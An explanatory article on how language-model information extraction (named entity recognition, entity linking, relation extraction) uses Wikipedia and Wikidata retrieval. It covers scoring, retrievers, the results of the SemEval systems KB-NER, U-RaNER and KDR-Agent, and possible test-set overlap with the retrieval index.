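# Grounding language-model information extraction in Wikipedia and other knowledge bases: retrieval, source attribution and errors

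## What does it mean to ground information extraction in an encyclopedia?

Information extraction is the task of turning free text into structured records that a computer can sort, count and query. A record may hold the names in a text, the things those names refer to, or the relations and events that connect them. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, now do much of this work. Short texts often leave out what a reader needs to interpret a name, so many systems first look the name up in a knowledge base, an organised store of facts about people, places and things. They then pass what they find to the model together with the text. Grounding an extraction means giving the model this outside information to work from. The knowledge base is most often Wikipedia or its companion database Wikidata, and the retrieved passage, called a snippet, is often the opening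 paragraph of an article.

### The tasks and how researchers score them

Named entity recognition (NER) marks each stretch of text that names something, called a mention, and gives it a type. In "Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in Bellevue", it labels "Jeff Bezos" a person, "Amazon" an organisation and "Bellevue" a location. The standard scheme predates today's language models. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, reported on a competition among sixteen systems that used four types: persons, locations, organisations, and a miscellaneous class that included both "Italian" and "1000 Lakes Rally".

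Entity linking decides which knowledge-base entry a mention refers to. In the example, "Amazon" refers to the company, not the river, and "Bellevue" refers to the city in Washington State, not the one in Nebraska. Relation extraction finds the relations a text expresses between mentions and writes them as triples, such as (Amazon, founded by, Jeff Bezos). Relation completion looks for the missing member of a triple, such as (Jeff Bezos, educated at, ?). The answer here is Princeton University, which the example sentence does not mention.

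Event extraction records what happened and who took part. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) breaks it into steps. A system finds the trigger, the word that most clearly signals the event, and gives the event a type. It then attaches the participants, time and place, each with a role. In "Bezos founded Amazon in Bellevue", the trigger is "founded", Bezos is the founder, Amazon is the organisation and Bellevue is the place. Further steps merge reports of the same event and put events in order.

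Suppose a system reads the Bezos sentence and returns two mentions, "Jeff Bezos" as a person and "Amazon" as a location, and misses Bellevue. Precision is the share of its outputs that are right, 1/2. Recall is the share of the right answers that it found, 1/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.40$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two, so a system cannot earn a high F1 by marking every capitalised word. The CoNLL rules also require an exact match, so a system that marks only "Bezos" instead of the full name is scored as having one false positive and one missed mention. When there are many types, micro-F1 pools all the mentions, while macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of each type, so rare types count as much as common ones.

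### What a short text leaves open

The best system of 2003 reached an F1 of 88.76% on English news. The task was relatively easy because news has capital letters and full sentences, and the four types are broad. A search query or headline typed in lower case, such as "amazon hits record high", could be about the company's share price or the river's water level, and the four words alone aren't enough to tell which.

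In *MultiCoNER v2*, Fetahu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a test around ambiguous names, with 33 entity types in 12 languages. "Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone" may be a book or a film, and "Inside Out" and "Among Us" can be titles or ordinary words. Airports are named after notable people, so a model that sees little context mistakes them for people. The researchers kept only sentences of 28 to 128 characters. *SemEval-2023 Task 2* (2023), which describes the competition that used the data, adds that they lower-cased the words and removed the punctuation. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that they trained on this data, scored a macro-F1 of 0.63 on the mixed-language test and 0.53 on the English one.

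The average score hides large differences between entity types. In English, the model scored 0.83 on towns and other settlements and 0.72 on artists, but 0.37 on scientists and 0.19 on private companies. A sentence that mentions a company seldom shows whether it is publicly listed, and Fetahu and colleagues cite the distinction between private and public companies as a case where outside knowledge can help. The low score may also be partly due to scarcity, since private companies make up only 1,888 of the roughly 16 million entities gathered from Wikidata.

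A language model brings some outside knowledge of its own, called parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can recall from training without a source in front of it. This works well for names that occur often in text and badly for the long tail, the many people, products and places that few texts mention. Parametric knowledge also leaves out anything that came after training, such as a newly founded company, and if an old name has since been given to someone or something new, the model will recall the earlier bearer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) started from the problem that a model cannot easily extend or revise what its parameters hold, whereas an editor can change an article in a minute.

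### The parts of Wikipedia and Wikidata that extractors use

Much of Wikipedia's value for this work comes from how it organizes names. Bunescu and Paşca described the useful features in *Using Encyclopedic Knowledge for Named Entity Disambiguation* in 2006, and they have changed little since. Every article has a unique title, usually the most common name of its subject, with a qualifier in brackets where the name is ambiguous, as in "John Williams (composer)". A redirect forwards an alternative name to the right article. Those for the United States included "USA", "Estados Unidos" and the misspelling "Untied States". A disambiguation page lists the articles that share a name. The one for John Williams had 22 entries, including a composer, a wrestler and a soldier with the Victoria Cross. A program can combine titles, redirects and disambiguation pages into a table that maps each name to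 everything it might refer to.

Unlike a table of names, a hyperlink records which entity an editor meant by particular words on a page. For instance, an editor might link "the Vatican" to the article "Vatican City". Each such link is a hand-made example of entity linking, and Bunescu and Paşca collected 1,783,868 of them for ambiguous names alone.

The opening of a Wikipedia article normally defines its subject. Kazama and Torisawa (2007), in *Exploiting Wikipedia as External Knowledge for Named Entity Recognition*, took a category label from each entry's first sentence and fed it to a named-entity recogniser. The opening paragraph is still the usual snippet for the same reason. Many articles also have an infobox, a table beside the text with fields such as founder and headquarters.

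Wikidata stores infobox-style facts as statements, each with an item, a property and a value, such as (Amazon, founded by, Jeff Bezos). Extracted triples have the same form, so Wikidata is convenient both for looking up facts and for storing results. Its "instance of" statements give a thing's type, and its "subclass of" statements link narrow types to broader ones. This hierarchy needs work before use. Fetahu and colleagues found types that led back to themselves and entities that fell under several of their 33 types, which they sorted out partly by hand.

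They then used the cleaned types to label their test automatically. A Wikipedia link shows which entity a name refers to, and Wikidata supplies the type. This makes a very large test practical, but a system that consults Wikipedia during the test is consulting the source of the correct answers. Its gains there may well be larger than on hospital notes or customer emails, where names often have no Wikipedia article.

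### Keyword search and dense retrieval

The component that takes a query and returns ranked passages is the retriever, and the classic kind matches words. BM25, the most common formula, uses the ingredients that *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022) lists for its keyword retriever: the number of times *n* that a query word *w* occurs in a passage *p*, the number of passages *N* that contain the word, and the length of the passage against the average. In its usual form, for a collection of *M* passages, the score is

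$$\text{score}(q,p)=\sum_{w \in q}\log\frac{M-N+0.5}{N+0.5}\cdot\frac{n\,(k_1+1)}{n+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\text{length}(p)}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

The logarithm makes rare words count for more, so "Bezos" gets nearly all the weight in the query "Bezos company". The fraction makes each repetition of a word add less to the score than the one before, and it lowers the scores of long passages. The constants *k*₁ and *b* control the strength of these two effects.

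Dense retrieval compares meanings instead of words. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained two neural networks, one for questions and one for passages, that each turn their input into a list of 768 numbers. A passage's score is the dot product of its list and the question's list. Each training question comes with a passage that answers it and others that do not, and training adjusts the networks so that the right passage scores highest. The system computes the lists in advance for about 21 million 100-word blocks of English Wikipedia, so at search time it only has to encode the question and find the passages that score highest. For the paper's example question, "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", a useful passage contains the words "the villain Sauron". A dense retriever can place "bad guy" and "villain" close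 together, while BM25 gives no credit for that match.

Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever put an answer among its top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions that people had typed into Google, against 59.1% for BM25, which ranks passages by matching words. On another set of questions, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this is partly because the people who wrote those questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words. The dense retriever's lead on ordinary questions may not carry over to extraction, where the query is often just a name, because word matching handles rare names well. Karpukhin and colleagues also removed tables, infoboxes, lists and disambiguation pages before building the index, so a search over it can never return them.

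### The snippet as aid and the snippet as source

How much a bad snippet matters depends on how it is used. In NER, a snippet helps the model label names in the input sentence. The article on Amazon, the company, may help a model label the name in the Bezos sentence as an organisation. However accurate that article is, it doesn't help with "The boat went up the Amazon", because the label has to fit the sentence. *Enhancing Hindi NER in Low Context* (2025) describes a system that retrieves Wikipedia text to help with difficult names, but still labels only the Hindi input.

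In relation completion, the retrieved snippet is the source of the missing fact. The Bezos sentence contains nothing about where he studied, so the university in the record comes from the retrieved article. If someone has changed Princeton to Yale in that article, the record will have Yale too.

Errors affect the two tasks differently. A wrong founding year in the Amazon article does no direct harm to NER, since no label depends on the year. An error leads to a wrong label only if it misidentifies the entity, as when the search returns the river, and the model follows the snippet over the text. The model can still avoid this mistake by using the word "founded" in the text. In completion, there is usually no other text to check the article against, so an accurate article about the wrong person does as much damage as a false one about the right person. Bunescu and Paşca warned of this using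 three people named John Williams, since a program that pools facts by name could record that the composer fought at Rorke's Drift. Checking a label requires the original sentence, while checking a completed triple requires the version of the article that the system read.

Some tasks depend on both the text and the knowledge base. In entity linking, the knowledge base supplies the candidates and their descriptions, and the text determines which candidate is right. If the right entry does not exist, a system will pick a wrong one unless it can answer "none of these". Bunescu and Paşca added this option by requiring the best candidate to reach a minimum score.

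In relation extraction, a model can take facts from the encyclopedia instead of just using it to interpret the text, and this can go unnoticed. Given the Bezos sentence and the Amazon article, a model may return (Amazon, headquarters, Seattle), which is true but not stated in the sentence. This triple may be useful for filling a database, but it is an error when the goal is to extract what a particular document states. An evaluation that checks only whether triples are true will count it as correct.

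Knowledge stored in a model's parameters complicates both cases. When Lewis and colleagues tested their system on the Google questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. It must have used partial clues in the passages or its own parameters. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a retrieved passage supplied it.

"Retrieval augmentation" can also mean retrieving labelled examples, or demonstrations, from a training set rather than an encyclopedia and placing them in the prompt, the input that the model receives. For the Bezos sentence, a demonstration might be "Steve Jobs founded Apple in Los Altos" with its three names already marked. It shows the model where a name starts and ends and which types to use, but contains no information about Amazon. *URA-NER* (2026) retrieves demonstrations in this way, then, after finding candidate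 names, retrieves again using the words around each name to get the types right. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025) retrieves knowledge instead, adding definitions from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, to the prompt. One of its set-ups includes these definitions but no labelled examples, so the researchers can see the effect of the knowledge by itself. When an experiment adds both at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributes to any gain.

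### From name lists to models that search

The oldest form of outside knowledge in this field is the gazetteer, a list of known names. Eleven of the sixteen teams at CoNLL-2003 tried to use information beyond the training data, and all eleven used gazetteers. Among the five that added only gazetteers and reported the effect on English, the lists removed between 1% and 22% of the errors. Lists still help on hard text. *MultiCoNER* (Malmasi, Fang and colleagues, 2022), the predecessor of the 33-type test, reported an average macro-F1 of 54% for XLM-RoBERTa and about 30 points more for a system with gazetteers. But lists alone can't settle whether "Amazon" means the company or the river, because the name is on both lists.

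Bunescu and Paşca linked names to Wikipedia articles by comparing a window of 55 words around each name with the text of each candidate article. Often, informative words near the name did not appear in the right article because it was too short or used synonyms. So they also learned which words go with which Wikipedia categories. For example, "concert" and "conducted" suggest a composer even if the composer's article contains neither word.

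Knowledge bases then became a source of training data. In distant supervision, a program takes a triple from the knowledge base, finds sentences that mention both of its entities, and labels them all as examples of the relation. This yields far more examples than people could label by hand, but some of the labels are wrong. For example, "Jeff Bezos left Amazon's offices at noon" would be labeled as an example of "founded by".

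Lewis and colleagues gave retrieval-augmented generation its name in 2020. Their system fetches several Wikipedia passages with the dense retriever, has a text generator work out how probable each answer is given each passage, and adds up the results, weighted by the retriever's confidence in the passage:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \approx \sum_{\text{top passages}} p(\text{passage} \mid \text{input}) \times p(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}, \text{passage})$$

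Training raises the score of whichever passages make the correct answer more likely, so nobody has to mark the right passage. The system, whose generator has 400 million parameters, answered 44.5% of the Google questions exactly. The best version of T5, which has 11 billion parameters and no retrieval, answered 36.6% exactly.

Most systems that now go by that name simply paste the passages into the prompt. Li and colleagues observe that developers can often replace a purpose-trained extractor by prompting a general model, sometimes without any labelled examples. Current models can also write their own search queries, read the results and search again. They can therefore also make mistakes in choosing what to look up, which the designers of 2006 fixed in advance.

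## How do trained extractors use retrieved Wikipedia text, and what do they gain?

Before general-purpose models could extract information well from a prompt alone, developers fine-tuned smaller models, training them further on labelled examples of the task. The designs of the fine-tuned systems from 2022 and 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, but the systems' results are still the largest controlled evidence on retrieval. Two competitions, both using MultiCoNER data, tested dozens of these systems on the same sentences, and several teams ran their extractors with and without retrieved text. The 2022 competition covered 11 languages and had 217,818 test sentences in English alone. The 2023 competition used the harder set with 33 entity types.

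### How KB-NER works

The most successful system of 2022 was KB-NER, which came first in 10 of the 13 tracks. In *DAMO-NLP at SemEval-2022 Task 11*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) describe downloading Wikipedia in all 11 languages and building a search index from it. Each entry contains a sentence, its paragraph and the article title. The search engine can match a query against the sentences or the titles. The English part of the index has about 224 million entries.

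KB-NER keeps Wikipedia's hyperlinks as markers in the text. In "Steve Jobs founded Apple", one pair of markers encloses "Steve Jobs" and another encloses "Apple". Each opening marker contains the title of the linked article. The markers show exactly where each name starts and ends, but they do not give the entity's type.

To label a sentence, KB-NER uses the whole sentence as the query and retrieves the ten entries that match it best. It puts each article's title in front of the retrieved text and adds the results to the input in order of rank. The underlying model, XLM-RoBERTa, can read only 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so KB-NER cuts off whatever does not fit. English test sentences averaged 10 tokens on their own and 218 with the retrieved text.

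XLM-RoBERTa turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the text around it. KB-NER then labels only the tokens of the original sentence, so the retrieved text can change a label only by changing the vectors *v* of those tokens. The last layer, a conditional random field, gives each possible sequence of labels *y* a probability, given the sentence *x* and the retrieved text *r*:

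$$p(y \mid x, r)=\frac{\prod_i \psi(y_{i-1},y_i,v_i)}{\sum_{y'}\prod_i \psi(y'_{i-1},y'_i,v_i)}, \qquad \psi(y_{i-1},y_i,v_i)=\exp\left(W_{y_i}^{\top}v_i+b_{y_{i-1},y_i}\right)$$

The term with *W* measures how well a label fits the token, and *b* measures how well it follows the label before it. For instance, "inside a group name" can follow "start of a group name" but not "start of a location". The sum in the denominator runs over all possible label sequences, so the probabilities add up to one. Wang and colleagues trained about ten versions of the model for each track and kept the names that more than half of the versions found.

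One English test query reads "köpings is rate". Without retrieval, the model labels "köpings" as a location and leaves out "is", which looks like an English verb. The search returns a page on the abbreviation "Kis", which lists "Köpings IS, a Swedish sports club", the article on the town of Köping, and a biography of a player from the club's youth team. All three contain the club's full name, though none is an article about the club. With this text in the input, the model labels "köpings is" as a group.

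KB-NER can also search a second time, matching the names it found in the first round against article titles. When Wang and colleagues supplied the correct names on the development data (a small labelled set for comparing designs), the second search clearly helped in Hindi, Bangla and the code-mixed track, whose sentences mix languages. With the model's own predictions, only the code-mixed track improved, from 85.16 to 88.97, while Hindi fell from 84.78 to 83.36 and Bangla from 84.83 to 84.37. The researchers suspect that wrong names made the queries worse, since the model found names much less accurately in Hindi and Bangla than in code-mixed text. They kept the second search only for code-mixed text.

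### How much KB-NER gained

Across the 13 tracks, KB-NER reached an average macro-F1 of 88.13, against 73.74 for the same design without retrieval. The test sentences came from Wikipedia, from a collection of web questions and from Bing queries, and Wang and colleagues broke the results down by source. The last column shows the share of the gap to a perfect score that retrieval closed.

| Source of test sentences | F1 without retrieval | F1 with retrieval | Gain in points | Share of shortfall removed |
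|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 86.02 | 93.76 | 7.7 | 55% |
| Web questions | 70.65 | 83.84 | 13.2 | 45% |
| Search queries | 62.83 | 82.41 | 19.6 | 53% |

Search queries gained the most points, but they also started with the lowest scores. Retrieval removed roughly half of the shortfall in every row, so we can't conclude from these figures that it works better on queries than on Wikipedia's own sentences.

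USTC-NELSLIP, the runner-up in most tracks, used a gazetteer built from Wikidata and did not retrieve passages. It averaged 86.09, two points behind KB-NER, but beat KB-NER in Chinese, Bangla and code-mixed text. A list of names and their types therefore seems to provide much of the benefit of an encyclopedia.

Wang and colleagues also compared Wikipedia with Google Search on the development data. In English, F1 was 87.13 without retrieval, 92.46 with Google results and 95.82 with Wikipedia paragraphs. Google searched far more text but was slower, at 1.5 sentences a second against 64.5 for the local Wikipedia index. At Google's speed, the English test alone would have taken about 40 hours, and teams had seven days for all the languages.

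The best snippet length depended on the language. Whole paragraphs worked best in seven languages, and in English the matching sentence alone scored 87.62, hardly better than no retrieval. In German, Chinese, Hindi and Bangla, single sentences beat paragraphs by 1.5 to 2.4 points. In Chinese, paragraphs did slightly worse than no retrieval.

### More sources and more text: U-RaNER

For the 2023 competition, a partly new team from the same group extended KB-NER into U-RaNER (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *DAMO-NLP at SemEval-2023 Task 2*). They first ran KB-NER on the new data to see where it failed. It found names with an average F1 of 97.21 but assigned the correct type, out of 33, to only 90.35% of them. To help with types, they added Wikidata as a second source, and they used three kinds of search.

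Their example is the sentence "from 1995 to 2011 deal hudson was the magazine's publisher". The first search, which is KB-NER's, uses the sentence as the query and returns similar Wikipedia text, including a statement that Hudson became publisher of the Catholic magazine *Crisis* in 1995. The second also starts from the sentence but returns the names of entities that it might mention, such as "Deal W. Hudson". The third starts after a program has picked out "deal hudson" as a likely name. The program looks the name up in a dictionary of Wikidata names and aliases, then adds the entity's "instance of" and "subclass of" values to the input. If Wikidata has no types for the entity in the language of the sentence, the program uses the English ones.

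The team also wanted the model to read the text that KB-NER had cut off at 512 tokens. U-RaNER divides the retrieved text into pieces that fit and pairs each one with the original sentence. XLM-RoBERTa reads each pair separately, which yields a different vector for the same token every time. U-RaNER then takes the maximum of these versions and passes it on to the labelling layer:

$$v_i=\max\left(v_i^{(0)},v_i^{(1)},\dots,v_i^{(m)}\right)$$

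Here *m* + 1 is the number of pieces. A clue in the last piece can now affect a label, although the model never reads all the pieces together. In tests with different amounts of retrieved text, F1 rose more slowly beyond about 1,024 tokens.

U-RaNER won 9 of the 13 tracks, with an average macro-F1 of 85.60 against 66.42 for a model without retrieval. The full system differs from that model in more than retrieval, so the step-by-step results on the validation data are more informative. These are micro-F1 scores and run higher. Adding Wikipedia text in the manner of KB-NER raised the average from 77.31 to 87.95. Training first on all languages together and then on each one brought it to 89.92, reading past the input limit to 91.15, and adding Wikidata's types to 92.77. The original idea, pasting in some relevant Wikipedia text, accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. Wikidata's types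 without any Wikipedia text reached 90.47, slightly more than Wikipedia text alone under the same training. (The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo, prompted without retrieval, scored 14.78 on this data, which says little about current models.)

### Does finding the name cause the right label?

Tan and colleagues divided the names in their validation data by whether they appeared in the text the old system had retrieved. In German, F1 was 85.90 for names that appeared and 79.57 for names that did not. The gap was about five points in Bangla and Chinese. They concluded that missing knowledge limited the system's performance.

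The six-point gap alone does not show that retrieval caused it. A name that turns up easily in a search is probably common and spelled in the usual way, and the model is more likely to have seen it in training. Towns may also turn up more often than obscure products, and they are easier to label. Scoring a model without retrieval on the same two groups of names would help separate these explanations. If the gap stayed at six points, retrieval would not be the cause.

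In Tan and colleagues' other figures, the model without retrieval scored 76.08 on all German names, below the 79.57 that the retrieval system scored on the names it had failed to find. If those names are harder than average, retrieval must have helped with them, perhaps because text on a related subject is useful even when it lacks the name. If they are not harder, difficulty cannot explain the gap. The scores for Bangla and Chinese follow the same order. The comparison is loose because the two models may have differed in other details of their training.

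Changing what the system retrieves gives stronger evidence, because the names to be labelled stay the same. Tan and colleagues measured how many names the retrieved text covered in four languages. Adding Wikidata raised coverage most in Chinese, by 12.6 points, and Chinese also had by far the largest gain in F1, from 84.11 to 90.38. Better coverage may not be the whole cause, since Wikidata supplies types as well as names.

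### What the other teams of 2023 found

In *garNER at SemEval-2023* (2023), Hossain, So and colleagues directly tested how the relevance of the added text affects results. They looked up each name in Wikipedia, took the summary of the page with exactly that title, and appended it to the sentence. They trained one set of models on plain sentences, one with summaries for names detected by a ready-made tagger, and one with summaries for the correct names from the labelled data. Averaged over the 12 languages, their XLM-RoBERTa models scored 68.8 on plain sentences, 69.0 with summaries for the detected names and 75.9 with summaries for the correct ones.

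The tagger accounts for most of the difference. On the English test set, it detected only 69,475 of the 377,802 names that the models had to label, along with 142,232 items that did not count as names in this data. Most of the added summaries were therefore irrelevant. But the score with correct names overestimates what a better tagger would achieve, because when every true name and nothing else has a summary, the model can also infer which words are names.

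Irrelevant text can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a sentence names a silent film whose title includes "currito", and the plain model labels the title correctly. The lookup finds that Currito is another name for a restaurant chain, and the model with the summary labels the word as food. The words "silent film" in the sentence pointed to the right label, but the word "restaurants" in the summary outweighed them.

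*SemEval-2023 Task 2* reports that another team, CodeNLP, joined several sentences from the data into one input and found that the extra text helped even when it was unrelated. This seems to conflict with the garNER result, but the two are compatible if the harm in garNER comes from text about a different entity with the same name. Such text provides specific evidence for a different answer, while unrelated sentences do not. CodeNLP's result also means that some of the gain from retrieval may come from longer inputs. An experiment that adds random Wikipedia paragraphs would measure how much, but neither KB-NER's nor U-RaNER's comparisons include one.

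Sometimes the test's own label is questionable. Tan and colleagues describe a sentence about a main event between "thales leites" and "jesse taylor". U-RaNER labels both as athletes because the retrieved text describes them as mixed martial arts fighters, but the test labels them "other person". The researchers count this as misleading retrieval, though a professional fighter is surely an athlete. Mukans and Barzdins (2023), in *RIGA at SemEval-2023 Task 2*, noticed the same kind of label error elsewhere in the data.

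Mukans and Barzdins replaced the search engine with a language model. They asked GPT-3 for up to 96 tokens of background on each sentence and gave this text to a smaller, fine-tuned model. F1 on their validation data rose from 69.9 to 74.0. Their two competition entries differ far more, scoring 52.36 without the background and 69.3 with it, but the validation scores are a closer comparison of the two inputs. Asking GPT-3 for the names themselves and passing its answers to the smaller model lowered the score to 67.6, so the background text was more useful than the answers. Unlike a Wikipedia paragraph, GPT-3's background text has no source that a reader could check.

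García-Ferrero, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *IXA/Cogcomp at SemEval-2023 Task 2*, trained one model to find names without giving them types, then used mGENRE, an existing entity linker, to choose a Wikidata entry for each. A final model picked the type using the sentence, the entry and the opening of the English Wikipedia article. The sentence alone is often not enough to determine the type. For example, a sentence that lists George Bernard Shaw, Mary Pickford and Margaret Thatcher as guests of a hotel doesn't show what any of them did for a living.

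García-Ferrero and colleagues gave the final model the correct names and varied the background knowledge it received. In English, it scored 79 with the sentence alone, 86 with the Wikipedia summary added, 88 with Wikidata's "instance of" and "occupation" values added instead, and 90 with both. As in U-RaNER, a few words of type information helped as much as a paragraph of prose. Finding the names was the weaker stage, with an F1 of about 90, and names missed there could not be recovered later.

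The system used English sources for every language because the Hindi and Bangla Wikipedias are small and many of their entities have an article only in English. Linking to Wikidata makes this possible, since each entry connects to the articles in all languages. Hindi and Bangla were among the system's most competitive languages. It scored 79.56 in Hindi, a point more than U-RaNER, but was about 11 points behind on average across all languages.

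Spelling mistakes weakened systems that depend on looking names up. The organisers had added simulated typing errors to 30% of the test sentences in seven languages. Across all entrants, F1 fell by 11.1 points when the error was in a name and by 4.3 when it was in another word. García-Ferrero and colleagues' score in Chinese fell from 70.35 on clean sentences to 48.37 on noisy ones, which they attribute to a linker that relies too much on the spelling of the name. NetEase.AI, which won the Chinese track with 84.05 against U-RaNER's 75.98, ran a spelling corrector first. Mukans and Barzdins' system lost less than five points in English, perhaps because GPT-3 could often recover the intended name from a misspelling.

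### Do the test sentences come from the index?

The most serious doubt about these gains is that KB-NER may find the test sentence itself, in its original Wikipedia article, with the answers partly marked by links. Some of the 2022 test sentences and all of the 2023 ones come from Wikipedia, and their labels are based on its links. KB-NER searches Wikipedia and keeps those links.

Wang and colleagues' own analysis shows that this happens often. They compared each sentence, character by character, with its top search result, on a scale where 1 means a complete match. In English, Spanish, Dutch, Russian, Turkish, Korean and Farsi, most values in the training and development data were close to 1, so they concluded that the search was returning the original documents. The test data looked the same except in Turkish, where values clustered around 0.5. They present the close matches as a sign that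 the results are relevant, but such matches also let a model learn during training to copy the marked names.

German, Chinese, Hindi and Bangla did not show this concentration of near-perfect matches, so they can be compared with the languages that did. The table shows KB-NER's average gain for each group.

| Languages | Gain on Wikipedia sentences | Gain on web questions | Gain on search queries |
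|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with mostly near-perfect matches | 10.6 | 13.2 | 19.5 |
| German, Chinese, Hindi, Bangla | 2.8 | 13.2 | 19.7 |

The gain on Wikipedia sentences is almost four times as large in the seven languages where the search usually finds the original sentence as in the other four, but the two groups gain the same on questions and queries. Worse Wikipedias or weaker models in the four languages should have reduced their gains on questions and queries too. Three of the four also had room to improve, since they started between 82 and 86, though German may not have. Most of the gain on Wikipedia sentences in the seven languages is therefore probably due to overlap with the retrieved text.

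Wikipedia's best snippets also beat Google's by more in the seven languages (between 3.4 and 13 points) than in the other four (less than one point). An encyclopedia index may be no better than web search for text that does not come from the encyclopedia, though it is still faster.

The link markers explain only part of the effect. When Wang and colleagues removed them from the matching sentences, F1 fell from 95.99 to 84.37 in Farsi and from 91.49 to 86.36 in Korean, as one would expect if the model had been copying. In English, though, the matching sentence hardly helped even with its markers, while the paragraph around it added almost nine points. It is unclear why the languages differ so much. The researchers did not test paragraphs without markers, so the share of the gain that comes from copying is unknown.

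The 2023 results are harder to interpret because that test has no questions or queries for comparison. U-RaNER's average gain over the model without retrieval was 22.9 points in the eight languages where it won and 11.2 points in the other four, which were the same four as before (German, Chinese, Hindi and Bangla). These four also had smaller training sets, which may account for some of the difference.

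The 33 types also come from Wikidata, so an "instance of" value is almost the answer itself. This may be why short type statements did so well compared with whole paragraphs. Such a lookup is a good method for sorting names into Wikidata's categories, but it is likely to help less when a company has its own categories, such as current and former suppliers.

The gains on questions and queries show that retrieval can help even when it cannot find the test sentence. Bing queries do not come from Wikipedia articles, yet F1 rose by about 20 points on them, equally in both groups of languages. But these results do not show whether retrieval helps with names that Wikipedia hardly mentions, such as those in hospital notes. KB-NER could correct "köpings is" because several pages contain the club's full name. Without such pages, a search would usually return passages about something else. Hossain and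 colleagues trained models with mostly irrelevant summaries, and those models gained almost nothing on average.

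## How do prompted language models use Wikipedia snippets, and what do they gain?

KB-NER learned from thousands of labelled sentences how to use the text it retrieved. A prompted model has no such training, so it must infer from the prompt alone which names to extract, where they begin and end, and how a Wikipedia paragraph relates to the sentence. The prompt can also include aids such as type definitions, labelled examples and a request to check the answer, and most published systems combine several of these with the Wikipedia text.

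### How KDR-Agent works

KDR-Agent, from *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Multi-Domain Low-Resource In-Context NER* (Mu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), is meant for tasks with only a few labelled examples. It looks up names in Wikipedia and divides the work among several calls to the same language model.

The first call, the planner, reads the sentence and the list of types. It picks out concepts that need background knowledge and writes a search query for each, up to five. It also lists up to five names that could have more than one type.

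A program then sends each query to Wikipedia through the MediaWiki API, which lets software read the encyclopedia, and keeps the opening section of the matching article. It uses only information from before May 1, 2025, so that others can repeat the experiment. A query that matches no article adds nothing to the prompt.

In another call, the model writes a short explanation of what each ambiguous name means in the sentence. It receives the sentence and the flagged names but not the Wikipedia text, so it relies on context and what it learned in training.

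The main prompt contains the sentence, the task instruction, a definition of each type, five or ten worked examples, the Wikipedia snippets and the explanations. The worked examples are the same for every sentence in a dataset, and each shows correct labels alongside deliberate mistakes, such as a name with its last word missing. After the model answers, a review call checks the answer for wrong boundaries, wrong types, spurious names and missed names, and a last call corrects it. In Mu and colleagues' formulas, neither call receives the snippets again.

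In an invented example, the system has to mark diseases in a sentence from a medical abstract, "APC mutations are common in colorectal cancer". The planner would probably flag "APC", which can stand for a gene, a bowel disease or a kind of immune cell. The query "APC gene" might lead to the article "Adenomatous polyposis coli", which opens by describing a protein. The disambiguation step might add that "APC" is a gene here because the next word is "mutations". The model would then mark "colorectal cancer" but not "APC", and the review would probably change nothing.

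### What retrieval contributes to KDR-Agent

Mu and colleagues ran an ablation with GPT-4o, removing one part of the system at a time. They used the NCBI corpus of disease names in medical abstracts, the OntoNotes 5.0 news data and a set of tweets called Twitter NER-7. The table shows F1, with the change from the full system in brackets.

| Version | NCBI | OntoNotes | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
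| Full system | 79.41 | 71.85 | 60.87 |
| No retrieval | 76.21 (−3.20) | 71.70 (−0.15) | 59.34 (−1.53) |
| No disambiguation | 75.49 (−3.92) | 70.73 (−1.12) | 55.81 (−5.06) |
| Neither of these | 74.16 (−5.25) | 69.94 (−1.91) | 55.07 (−5.80) |
| No review and correction | 75.91 (−3.50) | 70.17 (−1.68) | 57.81 (−3.06) |
| No deliberate mistakes in the examples | 78.36 (−1.05) | 70.69 (−1.16) | 58.99 (−1.88) |

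Retrieval helps most with disease names and hardly at all with news. The ablation has one score per version and no margin of error, so the 0.15-point difference on OntoNotes could easily be chance. Removing the disambiguation step lowers the score more than removing retrieval does on all three datasets, although disambiguation uses no outside text.

The gain from retrieval also depends on whether the prompt includes the disambiguation step. On NCBI, a dataset of disease names, retrieval adds 3.20 points with that step and 1.33 without it (from 74.16 to 75.49). On Twitter, it adds 1.53 points with the step and 0.74 without. The pattern reverses on OntoNotes news text, where retrieval adds 0.15 points with the step and 0.79 without.

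With GPT-4o, KDR-Agent scores an average of 7.3 points higher over ten datasets than Code-IE, the best of the five other methods tested. Code-IE retrieves labelled examples and writes the prompt in the style of program code. On the three datasets used in the ablation, KDR-Agent's lead over Code-IE is 7.4, 6.2 and 8.7 points, and it falls to 2.2, 4.3 and 2.9 points without retrieval or disambiguation. Much of its advantage must therefore come from the definitions, examples, review and wording of the prompt.

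The pattern across datasets also suggests that Wikipedia is not the main cause of the lead. The lead is largest, at 13.1 points, on restaurant queries, where the types include price, opening hours and rating. Wikipedia contains little that would help a model recognize "cheap" as a price.

The type definitions may account for much of the system's lead, but Mu and colleagues did not test it without them. They also did not run a control with random Wikipedia paragraphs, which was missing for KB-NER and U-RaNER too.

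They call the snippets "source-attributed", but did not measure how often a snippet was about the right entity or whether naming its source made any difference. The ablation removes the snippet and its source together. Keeping the text and removing only the source would show whether the label affects accuracy. A different test would be needed to show whether the label helps readers check extracted facts.

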